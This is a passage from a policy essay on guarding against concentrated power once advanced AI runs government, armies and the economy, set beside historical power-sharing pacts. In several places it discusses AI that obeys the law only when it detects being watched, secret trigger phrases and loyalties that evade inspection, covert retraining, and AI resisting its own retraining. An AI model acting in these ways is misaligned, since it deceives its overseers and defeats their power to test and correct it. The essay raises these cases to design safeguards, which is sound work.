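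The loss of personal responsibility would matter in everyday government too. *Law-Following AI* describes a hypothetical prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to prevent permanent damage to his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and his eyesight is damaged. If the warden is human, the prisoner can sue her, and the state will probably pay the damages for her. If the warden is an AI system, he can't sue it, because US civil rights law applies only to persons. He may not be able to sue the state either, and the medical staff did nothing wrong, because they believed the note. A new law could make the state pay, but money wouldn't repair his eyesight, whereas an AI warden that refused to forge the note would have prevented the damage.

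Existing laws place duties on people and organisations, so an AI system currently has no legal duties to break. O'Keefe and his colleagues propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have duties but not necessarily rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically reviews the proposal in *The Law-Following AI Framework* and looks for existing legal parallels, including one in Spain.

Congress could enforce the rule by refusing to fund government AI that hadn't passed a test of whether it follows the law. Similar rules generally keep people with serious criminal convictions out of the FBI and the armed forces. Governments could also keep humans in the posts where AI could do the most harm, but O'Keefe and his colleagues doubt that governments could avoid using AI agents for long, because foreign rivals might use them and unaided humans may not be able to supervise advanced AI.

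Passing a test doesn't prove that a machine will behave the same way afterwards. It might obey the law only when it detects signs of being watched, or a secret phrase might switch off its limits. Inspectors who don't know the phrase could run a million tests without finding it.

Even a machine that followed the law perfectly could serve a tyrant who controlled the legislature. In 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to pass laws without it, and in 1935 a new law stripped Jews of full citizenship. A machine that followed German law would have enforced that one. A constitution that is hard to change would offer some protection, but Davidson points out that modern leaders often weaken democracy step by step, and many of those steps may be legal. Human officials and judges sometimes soften or resist laws they find unjust. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan agree that the law is not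 a complete guide to morality, and would also give AI some ethical limits. But they prefer to rely mainly on the law, because voters have more say over it than over a company's idea of ethics.

### Who interprets the law

Most unlawful orders come with a legal argument. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that the CIA could lawfully waterboard prisoners. The department later withdrew the advice, but only after interrogators had relied on it. A government AI that had to accept the president's lawyers as the final authority on the law would have followed that advice too.

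The president's lawyers might insist that government AI should accept the president's interpretation of the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan discuss whether a statute requiring government AI to follow the law would interfere with the president's power to interpret the law for the executive branch. They think there are good arguments that it wouldn't, but worry that the current Supreme Court might disagree.

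Machines could instead treat the courts as the final authority, but this would give judges a power they have never had. Alexander Hamilton argued in 1788 that the courts were the least dangerous branch of government because they controlled neither the army nor the budget. If every armed machine obeyed the US Supreme Court without question, five of its nine judges could overrule everyone else. So the machines would also need limits on which orders they accepted from judges.

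Courts are also slow, so the machines would often have to decide for themselves. Suppose a police AI receives 1,000 orders and thinks each is 70% likely to be lawful. If its estimates are accurate, obeying them all would break the law about 300 times, and refusing them all would block about 700 lawful orders. The AI would do better to consider what happens if it is wrong about each order. A court can return a car that the police shouldn't have seized, so the AI could take the car and ask for a ruling afterwards. It should be much more certain that an order is lawful before it shoots anyone.

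*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, warns against relying on the machine's good character. It supports training AI to have limits, but argues that this can't replace democratic government and that nobody, including the AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. An AI that always overruled bad leaders might govern very well, but voters would then depend on its judgement and have no way to remove it if that judgement proved poor.

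### Who may retrain the machine

An AI that follows the law protects people only until someone retrains it to disobey, which can happen without any change in the law. *Liberty by Design* tells a story in which a general complains that his AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical. The company that supplies the AI depends on the military contract, so a few employees retrain it to obey him. Their colleagues work on separate projects and never find out.

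The right to retrain the machine may therefore matter more than the right to give it orders. *Liberty by Design* proposes that Congress should approve every new government AI, much as the Senate approves members of the cabinet. Congress could accept a system built by AI it already trusted, provided inspectors had watched the whole process. It could also accept a system whose training data and methods were public, after repeating the training itself. Each change would need the same approval, and the old version would stay in service until Congress approved the new one.

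A war or a cyberattack would put this arrangement under pressure. If an enemy found a flaw in the army's software, waiting a month for approval could be disastrous. But a president who wanted a more obedient army would have a strong reason to claim an emergency. Congress could allow urgent repairs that expired after a few days, or only those that didn't change how the machines responded to unlawful orders. The second rule might be difficult to apply, because it is often hard to tell what a change to a model will affect.

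The machine could also resist unlawful attempts to retrain it. This would stop the employees in the story, but it would be dangerous if a faulty machine wrongly classified its own repair as unlawful and resisted it. It seems safer to build machines that never resist retraining, and to make sure no small group can retrain them alone.

### Dividing command

Several branches of government could share control of military AI. Suppose each of three branches has a 10% chance of approving an unlawful order and a 10% chance of failing to approve a lawful one in time. If they decide independently, the overall chance of each error depends on how many branches must agree.

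| Approval needed | Chance that an unlawful order goes ahead | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One particular branch | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two approvals is better in both respects than relying on one branch. But this advantage disappears if one party controls two of the branches and they always vote together. The chance that an unlawful order goes ahead is then back to 10%.

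An army can't wait for a vote while missiles are in the air. One option is to let the president alone order defence against a foreign attack, but require a second approval before machines use force against people inside the country. A dishonest president might then describe protesters as foreign agents, so the machines would need some way to check the claim.

Control of spending is another way to divide power. *Liberty by Design* proposes letting Congress quickly stop paying for the executive's AI after discovering an abuse, because a month's delay could do as much damage as years of abuse do now. This would work if the government rented its computers from companies that needed the money. If the government owned the data centres and the power stations, they could keep running without a budget. A stronger version would have the machines stop unless Congress renewed their permission every month.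 But then a hostile minority in Congress, or a foreign spy who could block the renewal, might be able to disarm the country.

### Several suppliers

A government that buys its AI from several companies doesn't have to trust any one of them. Hadshar told Qureshi that plans to put all AI development into one institution generally worried her. She preferred an international body that would buy from several competing developers.

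However, competition might not make the models more lawful, because a president could buy from whichever company sold the most obedient model. In the story about the general, the company accepts government work partly because it thinks a more careless rival would take its place. The same legal standard would have to apply to every supplier.

Several suppliers could also check one another. *Liberty by Design* suggests starting with AI that humans have built and inspected, then using each generation to help check the next. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone tampers with each new generation without the usual inspectors noticing. After twenty generations, a single line of models has a 33% chance of being corrupt. With three separate lines, the two sound ones could spot and repair the third. If this always worked, and the lines failed independently, the checks would fail only if at least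 two lines were corrupted in the same generation, which has about a 2% chance of happening within twenty generations.

These figures are invented, but they show how important it is to keep the lines separate. If all three companies trained their models with help from the same AI, a secret loyalty could spread to every line. The calculation also assumes that a sound model always detects a corrupt one. If it never did, there would be a 26% chance that most of the lines would be corrupt after twenty generations.

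### Auditors and what they can demand

Someone has to inspect how companies train the models. Companies are reluctant to let outsiders in, because a single research idea can be worth a fortune to a competitor. *Liberty by Design* suggests using AI auditors that forget everything they saw unless they find a violation. This would protect trade secrets but also destroy evidence. If an auditor missed a secret loyalty and a better detection method later became available, nobody could recheck what the auditor had seen.

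METR's review of Anthropic in 2026 shows the limits of voluntary inspection, because the company could decide how much of the evidence readers saw. A nonprofit that inspects a company by invitation can criticise it or refuse to endorse its claims, but can't make it publish anything or stop training a model. An auditor with legal powers could demand documents and ask a court to punish a company that refused.

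Since 1978, US law has placed inspectors general inside federal agencies to look for abuses and report to Congress, but presidents can appoint and remove many of them. *Liberty by Design* proposes AI inspectors approved by both Congress and the executive. These would be no more independent than today's inspectors general if the executive could switch them off.

### AI for the people who oversee the government

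Hadshar told Qureshi that today's checks and balances developed over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not work when AI acts much faster. She thinks legislatures, courts and investigative journalists should have access to the best AI, so that the executive isn't the only one with it. She considers this more widely useful than inspecting models for secret loyalties, which would help with only one kind of takeover and might only change who succeeded in taking power.

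Suppose a tax agency run by AI makes a million decisions a day, and 100 of them are designed to hurt the president's opponents. Human inspectors who read 1,000 decisions at random have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one of the 100. An AI system could read them all. If it caught 95% of the abuses and wrongly flagged one in a thousand honest decisions, it would produce about 1,095 warnings a day, 95 of them real. People would still have a lot to investigate, but about one in 12 of the flagged decisions would be an abuse, compared with one in 10,000 of all decisions.

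*Liberty by Design* shows this kind of oversight in another story. A president tells the FBI's AI to build a case against his opponents, and it refuses because the order is illegal. He then claims that one of them is working with an enemy, and he has a foreign AI plant false evidence. The FBI's AI believes it. But an AI working for Congress has read the president's request and alerts a group of senators, who give it $10,000 worth of computing to follow the case. It finds signs that another AI has interfered with the evidence, and the president has to back down.

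The story illustrates why a law-following AI isn't enough on its own. The FBI's AI obeys the law, but it has no reason to doubt the evidence until someone with a different job examines it. However, the story assumes that Congress has already passed every law it needs and gives its own AI as much computing power as the president's AI has. In reality, the president's party might control Congress and prefer not to investigate.

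The overseers would also need to trust their own AI. A company could sell Congress a system that was excellent at finding government abuses but always missed the company's own. Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, told 80,000 Hours that politicians would have good reason to be suspicious if they asked ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and it recommended rules that favoured OpenAI.

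Shulman is nevertheless hopeful about honest AI advisers. AI might be easier to inspect than people, so rival parties could check for themselves that an adviser worked as promised. He thinks such advisers could have prevented much of the damage from COVID-19. Local officials in China, for example, may have held back bad news because they feared for their careers. If they could have followed an AI adviser that everyone trusted, they would have had less to fear from reporting the outbreak. Leaders could also have used the AI's public advice to justify unpopular decisions, and voters would have known when a leader ignored it.

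Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, objected that politics is about power as well as knowledge. An honest adviser would help a president who wanted to stop a pandemic, but it could also give a president who wanted to stay in office illegally a very accurate estimate of the chance of success. If an AI that everyone trusted announced that the president was about to cancel an election, citizens would know sooner than today, but they would still need a court or a legislature that could stop the president's machines.

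## Other sources of leverage for people whose labour is not needed

Dockworkers can strike without a court's help. While they stay at home, ships wait and their employer loses money. The employer can sack them but can't transfer their skills to more obedient workers. To replace labour as a source of leverage, people would need another way to hurt the interests of the powerful, and one that the powerful would find hard to take away. Most plans for life after advanced AI aim to replace people's wages, but few would give them another way to exert this kind of pressure.

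### Taxing an economy without wages

Any payment to people without jobs has to come from somewhere, and governments now rely heavily on taxing work. Taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of American government revenue in 2024 and 46% of British revenue, according to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of output:

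(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 50% of output when owners get a third of all income, 9.5% when they get 90%, and 1% when they get 99%.

Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxation to what people spend. A tax rate of about 37.5% on spending would raise as much as all American taxes do today. But spending taxes raise little if machine owners reinvest nearly everything in more machines, or if AI systems do so for their own purposes. The government would then have to tax the machines directly, which Korinek and Lockwood compare to deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. In their simplest model, the best yearly tax rate on machines equals the rate at which people discount the future,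 commonly about 4%.

Suppose the stock of machines would grow 20% a year without the tax. A 4% tax slows this growth to about 15%, and a 10% tax to 8%. People get two and a half times as much from the higher tax in the first year, but after about 14 years the lower tax brings in more. The best rate depends on how people value future income. If they gain less from becoming ever richer, the best rate in this example rises to about 11%.

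In this model, the government can collect the tax from whoever owns the economy. A real owner with that much power might refuse to pay, or move the machines abroad. Taxing capital can also be expensive. Dorrell cites IMF researchers who found that a 15% tax on capital income in Britain would cost households more than twice as much income as it raised. Companies that supplied most of a government's revenue would also expect it to listen to them. In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning warn of "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the American colonists' slogan.

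ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank, considers the threat to tax revenue overstated. It argues, based on its model, that labour's share of income would have to fall sharply before revenue dropped, because the economy would still be growing. If output grows 5% while labour's share slips from 60% to 57%, for example, total wages hardly change. This is a good reason not to panic about the budget, but taxpayers' leverage depends on the share of the budget they supply. If American taxes on employment stayed the same while all other revenue grew a hundredfold, their share of the total would fall from 67% to 2%.

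### Payments that someone can cancel

Under a basic income, the government pays everyone a regular sum of cash, whether or not they work. People can't hurt the government by refusing the money, but they can save it, hire a lawyer or donate to a campaign, so the payment may help them use other kinds of leverage. If everyone gets the same amount automatically, officials will also find it harder to punish one critic, though they can still cut everyone's payment.

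In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) think it may be too fatalistic to worry, as many people do, that a basic income would not last once the powerful no longer needed workers. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour employers don't value much, including the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly.

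They also explain how such support could continue. If one rich person cheats on his taxes, the others' taxes fund a legal system that makes him pay. The others keep paying because the system would punish them too.

But pensions are weaker evidence for this than they look. Retired people vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to need pensions themselves. Few owners of automated factories would expect to end up living on a basic income.

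Trammell and Ho admit that an arrangement among the rich could be fragile. By the same reasoning, robot owners might support everyone without any law if they happened to make a yearly gift to the rest of the population a condition of cooperating with one another. But a shock or a new deal among the owners could end the gifts, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on such gifts.

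Some companies have started making voluntary promises. Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, and a further 2% for every 50% the company grows above a baseline. The Blaze's *Big Tech plans 'universal basic income' fund* (2026) reports that the details depend on future shareholders and may change. Under an older proposal, the windfall clause, AI companies would promise in advance to share exceptional profits. Collective Intelligence Project's *Predistribution over Redistribution* gives the example of a company with profits equal to 10% of world output, which would give away about 1.81% of its profits. At today's output, that is about $26 a year for each person on Earth.

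### From cash to capital

People might be safer if they owned part of the automated economy. A sovereign wealth fund holds shares on the public's behalf, while "universal basic capital" would give people shares of their own. Trammell and Ho rank these and other proposals by how much control they give people over capital, and the table follows their order, from least to most.

| What people receive | What they could do to a government that mistreated them | How it could stop them |
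|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the owners | Very little | Pressure the owners to stop giving |
| Basic income | Spend it on lawyers and campaigns | Stop paying |
| Dividends from a public fund | Elect politicians who would run the fund differently | Ignore the election or empty the fund |
| Their own shares | Vote out directors who helped the government | Cancel the shares or overrule the shareholders |
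| Their own machines, with a switch | Shut down production | Remove the switches or arrest the holders |

A public fund gives the state more control over companies than taxation does, because the state can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even if a company moves abroad. But the fund gives people no new control over the state. Kuwait has a fund worth about $1 trillion, and the people who lost their citizenship could not use it to defend themselves. Like oil revenue, a big fund could make the government less dependent on voters.

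Hill and Menke report in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed that six large technology companies give the US government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. They object that his fund would gradually run down, whereas Norway's is permanent and now contributes more to the budget than oil does. If the United States spent only 4% of the $800 billion each year to make the fund last, each American would get about $94 a year. Hale (2026) reports in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the AI companies. At the same 4% rate, half of the same six companies would pay each American about $940 a year.

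Nobody could live on that today, but if the companies became a hundred times as valuable, the two stakes would pay $9,400 and $94,000. Korinek and Lockwood like shares because the payout is small if AI disappoints and large if it replaces most workers, when people would need the money.

Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the public to hold their shares as insurance against regulation. Voters who relied on AI profits would have a reason to oppose safety rules that reduced those profits.

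Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out capital instead of paying a basic income and letting people buy shares themselves. People who are used to living on wages and trusting the state might save too little. Wide ownership of capital may also protect people other than the owners, much as the American founders thought widespread gun ownership would protect neighbours from oppression. Finally, a large fund might invest more cheaply than millions of small savers.

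Who owns capital when machines take over the work could matter for a very long time. Today, money doesn't reliably buy the talent needed to beat a determined newcomer. Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has been far more successful. If anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the best AI engineer, people without money would have little chance of catching up. A family's position might then depend for generations on what it owned at the start, or on which country it lived in. Large falls in inequality have mostly followed wars, revolutions, plagues and the collapse of states, so it would be unwise to count on a peaceful correction later.

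### Claims that need an enforcer

The central objection, raised by Kulveit, is that legal claims such as shares depend on the state to enforce them. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the West Coast into camps. Many lost farms and shops they legally owned. The Supreme Court upheld their removal, and other Americans' property remained safe.

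Small shareholders might be safer if they held the same kind of shares as the rich. A government that cancelled small shareholders' shares would then alarm powerful people, who might defend the law to protect their own property. But the events of 1942 show that a government can take one group's property without threatening everyone else's.

A vote is a legal claim too. People can use it to threaten rulers with the loss of office, at much less risk than a strike or a revolt. But it works only if the government's machines obey the law. Putting a right into the constitution makes it harder to repeal, and *The Intelligence Curse* suggests constitutional requirements that governments meet people's basic needs. Even then, a court's order to pay would work only if the machines obeyed it.

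People who have both shares and votes can still use each to protect the other. Shareholders can pay for newspapers and lawsuits that defend elections, and voters can remove politicians who threaten dividends. A ruler who wanted to take both would have to defeat people who had money and a lawful way to organise. Having both is much better than depending on a monthly payment, but it would not protect people from a ruler who already controlled the courts and the army.

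### A switch that works without permission

Trammell and Ho's most extreme proposal is to give each citizen some valuable equipment and a device that can quickly direct it, shut it down or even destroy it. If robots did all the work, people could switch some of them off, just as strikers withdraw their labour.

Trammell and Ho concede that this may sound "cartoonish", and that building destruction mechanisms into critical infrastructure would be immensely risky if done wrong. They describe it mainly to show what direct control over capital would mean in its most extreme form, but they think it deserves a closer look if people are especially worried about politics in a world without valuable labour.

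Suppose a government could save 5% of output by cancelling everyone's dividends. People who held only shares would have to go to court. If they also had switches on a fifth of the country's machines, they could cut output by up to 20% without a court's help, and the government would lose much more than it saved. The threat works best if people can turn the machines back on, because the government can't recover a destroyed factory by giving in. People would also have to be able to live without whatever the machines produced, since the government might wait them out if they had switched off their own food supply.

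Such a veto is dangerous because the holders can misuse it. Suppose 1,000 people each have a switch that can shut down the whole electricity grid, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of using it, maliciously or by mistake. The chance that somebody shuts down the grid within a year is then 63%. Requiring 100 of them to act together would prevent nearly all accidents, but 100 extremists could still cut off power to hospitals. Requiring 900 would make that much harder, but a ruler could then disable the veto by arresting 101 people.

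Giving each person control over only a small group of machines would be safer. One saboteur could then do little damage, while a large strike would still be expensive. But nobody can divide a power grid or a port into millions of independent pieces, and many of the other machines would depend on both.

A ruler could also get around the switches by building new machines without them. If the number of machines doubled every year, a veto that initially covered a fifth of them would cover less than 1% after five years. The law would have to require a switch in every new machine, and someone would have to check compliance. Trammell and Ho suggest that the state might install switches more cheaply or quickly than millions of shareholders could. But the state could then secretly build in a way to bypass the switches that were supposed to restrain it.

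### Personal AI and the danger of misuse

Drago and Laine want people to have powerful AI of their own. Each system would closely follow its user's goals, rather than a company's idea of what people in general should want, and would draw on the user's judgement and local knowledge to earn them money. Drago and Laine also propose affordable computers that can run these systems at home, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. They would bar AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards.

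Huang and Manning suggest treating computing power as a public utility, with a basic allowance for everyone. But an allowance in someone else's data centre is another entitlement that the operator can cancel. A ruler would find it harder to take away millions of home computers, though these would still need electricity, and their owners might struggle to get newer chips.

Having a personal AI doesn't by itself let people put pressure on a government. If the user's knowledge adds nothing to the AI's work, a data centre can do the same work. Personal AI would be more useful for helping people act together, for example by tracking which companies had lobbied for a law or negotiating a contract among thousands of people. It could make votes and shares much more powerful, but it would not replace them.

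The case against giving everyone AI that could help make weapons is strong. If one person in 100 million wanted to start a pandemic, giving all 8.2 billion people the means would include about 82 who wanted to start one. A critical reader of Drago and Laine argues that any AI able to automate the whole economy must already be dangerously capable.

Drago and Laine agree that defences are needed and want governments to fund them urgently, as the United States did with COVID-19 vaccines. DNA suppliers would screen orders for dangerous sequences, cities would test sewage for new diseases, and AI would rewrite insecure software. They reject putting the technology under one authority instead, because emergency powers often outlast the emergency. They add that it would be harder for a rogue AI to take over a world in which many others had capable AI, unless the rogue AI could improve itself extremely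 fast.

This plan works only if the defences arrive before the dangerous models. Nobody can recall a model once millions of people have downloaded it. That stops a ruler from taking it away, but it also stops a good government from withdrawing a model that turns out to help terrorists. It seems more sensible to distribute AI that can give legal advice, organise campaigns and investigate officials, while restricting access to systems that can design diseases. This would not resolve Duvenaud's worry that a government might also restrict help with protests.

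### What to secure while people still have leverage

Huang and Manning argue that it could be a serious mistake to wait until the labour market has collapsed before introducing a basic income, because the people who need it will then have very little bargaining power to keep it adequate. Norway asserted its rights over North Sea oil at the start and now taxes the oil at 78%. This would have been harder after a few owners had become rich enough to control the government.

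Another reason to start early is that people can still buy shares out of their wages. Australia's compulsory retirement savings scheme began in 1991 and now holds $4.2 trillion, more than the country's yearly output, according to Noema's *Address 'Affordability' By Spreading AI Wealth Around*. A similar scheme for AI shares would need years to grow and couldn't collect contributions from people with no income.

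Drago and Laine would try to gain time by developing AI that works with people instead of replacing them. Acemoglu also calls for "pro-worker" AI, and told Fortune that taxing the rich wasn't enough because workers need to take part in growth (Angelo, 2026, *The Nobel laureate who cowrote 'Why Nations Fail'*). But Korinek and Lockwood note that steering technology in this way stops being effective once labour has lost most of its value. Steering technology can extend how long people have leverage, but they would still have to use that time to get something more permanent.

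Some protections would be much easier to remove than others. A new majority that wanted the money could repeal an ordinary law creating a basic income, and a government could spend a public fund in a few years. Taking shares from hundreds of millions of named owners would be harder, provided the owners could still vote and go to court. A constitutional right would be harder still to remove, but creating one in the United States normally requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, which might not come in time.

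The protections that are hardest to repeal are also the hardest to correct, so people could start with those that would do little damage if they proved mistaken, such as personal shareholdings and strong legal protection for elections. Switches on essential infrastructure should come much later, if at all. Companies can transfer shares by agreement, which avoids one problem with a sudden tax on existing wealth. Korinek and Lockwood say such a tax could be efficient in theory, but investors would see it as expropriation and might fear that the government would do it again.

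Countries without large AI companies have fewer shares to ask for, but they can bargain over land, water and electricity. Malaysia already places conditions on foreign AI investors, and Google's $15 billion investment there includes 600 million ringgit for water supplies, according to Lowyat.NET's *PM: Govt Exploring AI Wealth Fund For Malaysians*. The prime minister has also ordered a study of a national AI wealth fund, but the government hasn't decided who would pay for it or benefit from it.

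Some workers have already used their leverage to slow automation. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike and won protection against fully automated equipment. Their contract runs until 2030, when they will have to negotiate again and the ports may need them less.

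## How far the proposed arrangements match historical ones

People have often won guarantees while strong and then had to defend them after growing weaker. Their experience is some evidence about what might happen after advanced AI. For each case, it helps to ask who shared power, why leaving them out would have been damaging, what happened to everyone else, and what ended the arrangement.

### Pacts among the strong

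In May 1215 rebel barons captured London, and in June King John accepted Magna Carta, which barred him from raising certain taxes without consent. The barons didn't trust him, so clause 61 let them choose twenty-five barons to police him. If John broke the charter and didn't put things right within forty days, the twenty-five could seize his castles and lands until he did, but they could not harm him or his family. Clause 61 is close to the proposal that states with advanced AI should punish cheating with limited penalties. The barons could enforce the clause without a court because they had their own castles and knights.

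The pact collapsed within three months, when the pope annulled the charter at John's request and both sides went back to war. Seizing a king's castles looked much like rebellion, and neither side trusted the other to stop there. John died the next year, leaving a nine-year-old heir, and the boy's regents reissued the charter without clause 61 to win the barons back. In 1225 the young king confirmed it in return for a tax. The charter's promises outlasted the committee because later kings also needed money.

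The charter's most famous promise, that the king would not imprison people without a lawful judgement, covered only free men. Perhaps half the English population were unfree peasants. Another clause stopped the king from fining these peasants so heavily that they couldn't farm, but the 1217 version excluded the king's own peasants, which suggests that the barons were mainly protecting their own labour force. At least on paper, Parliament extended the promise of a proper legal process to people of every rank in 1354, which was 139 years after the barons had won it for themselves.

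England's settlement after 1688 lasted much longer. In *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue that it solved a commitment problem by making the Crown's promises to repay loans credible. Earlier kings had broken such promises, as Charles II did in 1672. After Parliament replaced James II, the Crown could no longer raise taxes without Parliament's consent, and kings knew that two of their predecessors had lost their thrones after defying it. Lenders responded by lending more, and government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in the 1730s.

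Critics doubt that the new constitution deserves so much credit. Gregory Clark found no sign in the returns on land that private property became safer after 1688, probably because it was fairly safe already. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh showed that the government's borrowing costs stayed high for decades and rose with each war. David Stasavage found that investors trusted the government more when it was run by the Whigs, whose supporters included many lenders. If he is right, the constitution protected lenders best when their allies held office, and similar protections in a treaty about AI might do little for someone with no allies in power.

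Wide share ownership may also have helped to limit the Crown's power. Puga and Trefler's *International Trade and Institutional Change* cites Saumitra Jha's research on about 500 members of the parliament that fought Charles I. Jha found that shares in overseas companies gave more of them an interest in trade, and so a common reason to oppose the king's control over it. This modestly supports the hope that people who own shares in an automated economy would defend one another's rights.

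But limits on the king did little for people outside the pact, and made some of them worse off. Only about 200,000 of England's five million people could vote. In Ireland, the share of land owned by Catholics fell from 22% in 1688 to 14% in 1703. In 1698 Parliament opened the African slave trade, until then a royal company's monopoly, to all English merchants, and the trade grew quickly. The settlement never broke down, and Parliament gradually gave more people the vote, starting with the reform of 1832.

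### How Venice closed its council

In medieval Venice, by contrast, power became less concentrated. The early doges ruled almost as monarchs, and most of those before 1032 came from three families. Then long-distance trade created rivals. Puga and Trefler report that 65 people endorsed an official document in 960 and 128 endorsed one in 982, about half of them from families that no earlier document mentions. In 1032 a silk merchant who had led a revolt became doge. From then on, doges could not appoint their successors and had to accept the decisions of two judges. In 1172 a crowd murdered a doge returning from a disastrous campaign against the Byzantine Empire, and the leading merchants set up a parliament, the Great Council. By 1192 the doge could do almost nothing without its approval.

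Poor Venetians could still get rich through a contract called the colleganza. An investor supplied all the money for a voyage and usually took 75% of the profit, and the merchant who sailed kept the rest. By the late thirteenth century, new families were taking council seats from the old ones.

Between 1297 and 1323, Venice's Great Council made membership hereditary. Puga and Trefler explain this with a model in which the richest families fear both competition and revolt. If they shut out everyone else, the newly rich will rebel, so they let the newly rich in and then join with them to exclude the rest. By the early 1330s, members had also reserved the most profitable trade for themselves. Records of 8,178 council seats and 6,959 noble marriages support this account, because the families that dominated the later trade were the ones that had been powerful before 1297. Some historians, however,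 have seen the change in membership as much less of a break with the past.

The nobles went on restraining one another and the doge until Napoleon conquered Venice in 1797, five centuries after they had excluded everyone else from power. Parties to managed competition could likewise stop admitting newcomers while still restraining one another, unless changing the admission rule required the consent of someone who would benefit from keeping it.

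### Great powers and small states

After Napoleon's defeat, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia began settling disputes at conferences, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. They admitted France in 1818, and none of the five fought another until 1854. The Concert is probably the closest historical match for managed competition, because its members kept competing for influence without trying to eliminate one another.

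France's quick return fits the coalition model. In January 1815 Britain and Austria were so worried about Russian and Prussian demands that they signed a secret alliance with France, which they had just defeated. France could no longer dominate Europe, but it was strong enough to give either side the advantage.

Small states kept or lost their independence depending on whether the great powers disagreed about them. After Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, the powers eventually guaranteed its independence and neutrality, largely because Britain didn't want France to control the Belgian coast. Russia, Prussia and Austria had guaranteed the independence of the Polish city of Kraków in 1815, but all three ruled restless Polish subjects and saw the free city as a danger. In 1846 Austria annexed it with the agreement of the other two.

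The partitions of Poland followed the same logic. Any member of the Polish parliament could block its decisions, and in 1764 Russia and Prussia agreed to preserve this rule, which kept Poland weak. After the Poles abolished it in 1791, Russia invaded. Prussia had promised in 1790 to defend Poland, but it refused to help and took a share of Polish territory in 1793.

A guarantee is therefore most reliable when at least one guarantor would lose something by breaking it. Suppose five rulers with automated armies all promised to respect a small country's independence. The country would be in Kraków's position if each ruler wanted part of its land for data centres, and closer to Belgium's if one of them needed it as a buffer against another.

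The Concert of Europe weakened as the balance of power changed. Britain and France fought Russia in the Crimean War, and by 1871 Prussia had defeated Austria and France and united most of Germany.

### Written agreements after civil wars

Enemies inside one country find it much harder to make peace than separate states do. Walter reports in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* that negotiations ended 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 but only 20% of civil wars. Civil war talks always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. States can keep their armies after a peace treaty, whereas rebels normally have to disarm and trust the government. Great powers with advanced AI would have no outside power to enforce their agreements, so they would have good reason to keep their own weapons.

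Many civil war settlements divide power in writing, much as an early deal between AI powers would. Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, studied 38 civil wars that ended by negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and found that peace was more likely to last when an agreement included more kinds of power sharing. They counted four kinds: political (such as cabinet seats), territorial (such as regional self-government), military (such as places for rebels in the army) and economic (such as a share of oil revenue).

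One reason may be that extra guarantees provide insurance when one fails. Hoddie and Hartzell's *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003) examined 16 agreements to share or divide military power, and found that peace was more likely to last where the parties fully carried out these terms. They did so in only half the cases, so other guarantees helped. Hoddie's *Managing Conflict after Civil War* (2014) adds that sharing power can make a leader's promise more believable, because it risks a revolt by his own hardliners. But the hardliners may win, as in Rwanda, where Hutu extremists opposed a peace agreement that promised extensive power sharing between Hutu and Tutsi, and carried out the genocide of 1994.

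A later test by Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020) was less encouraging. In *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, they collected 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 and repeated the analysis from Hartzell and Hoddie's later book. Each extra kind of power sharing went with a roughly 17% lower risk of renewed fighting, but the result wasn't statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. Only seats on commissions and similar bodies clearly went with longer peace. Unlike the book's analysis, theirs left out regional self-government and the Cold War years.

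The numbers also depend on what researchers count. *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building* (Sambanis, 2020) notes that studies have found from 9 to 53 cases of power sharing after civil wars. When Sambanis reran one well-known analysis with a different list of wars, the results changed dramatically. Researchers also have no good way to separate the effect of an agreement from the effect of whatever made the enemies willing to sign it. Two exhausted armies might agree to share power and then stay at peace only because they were exhausted.

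The most important finding for people without armies is that civil war became less likely where independent courts and civil liberties protected ordinary citizens, but not where leaders merely shared offices (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016, *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*). These protections may be the hardest to get. *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint* (Strøm, Gates and colleagues, 2017) found them fairly rare in countries with a current or recent civil war, where guaranteed offices were common. The people who negotiate are usually the ones who would get those offices.

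Written rules can also exclude people whom nobody represents in the negotiations. Bosnia's 1995 peace agreement reserved the country's three-person presidency for a Bosniak, a Serb and a Croat, so Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for election to it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2009 that this was discrimination.

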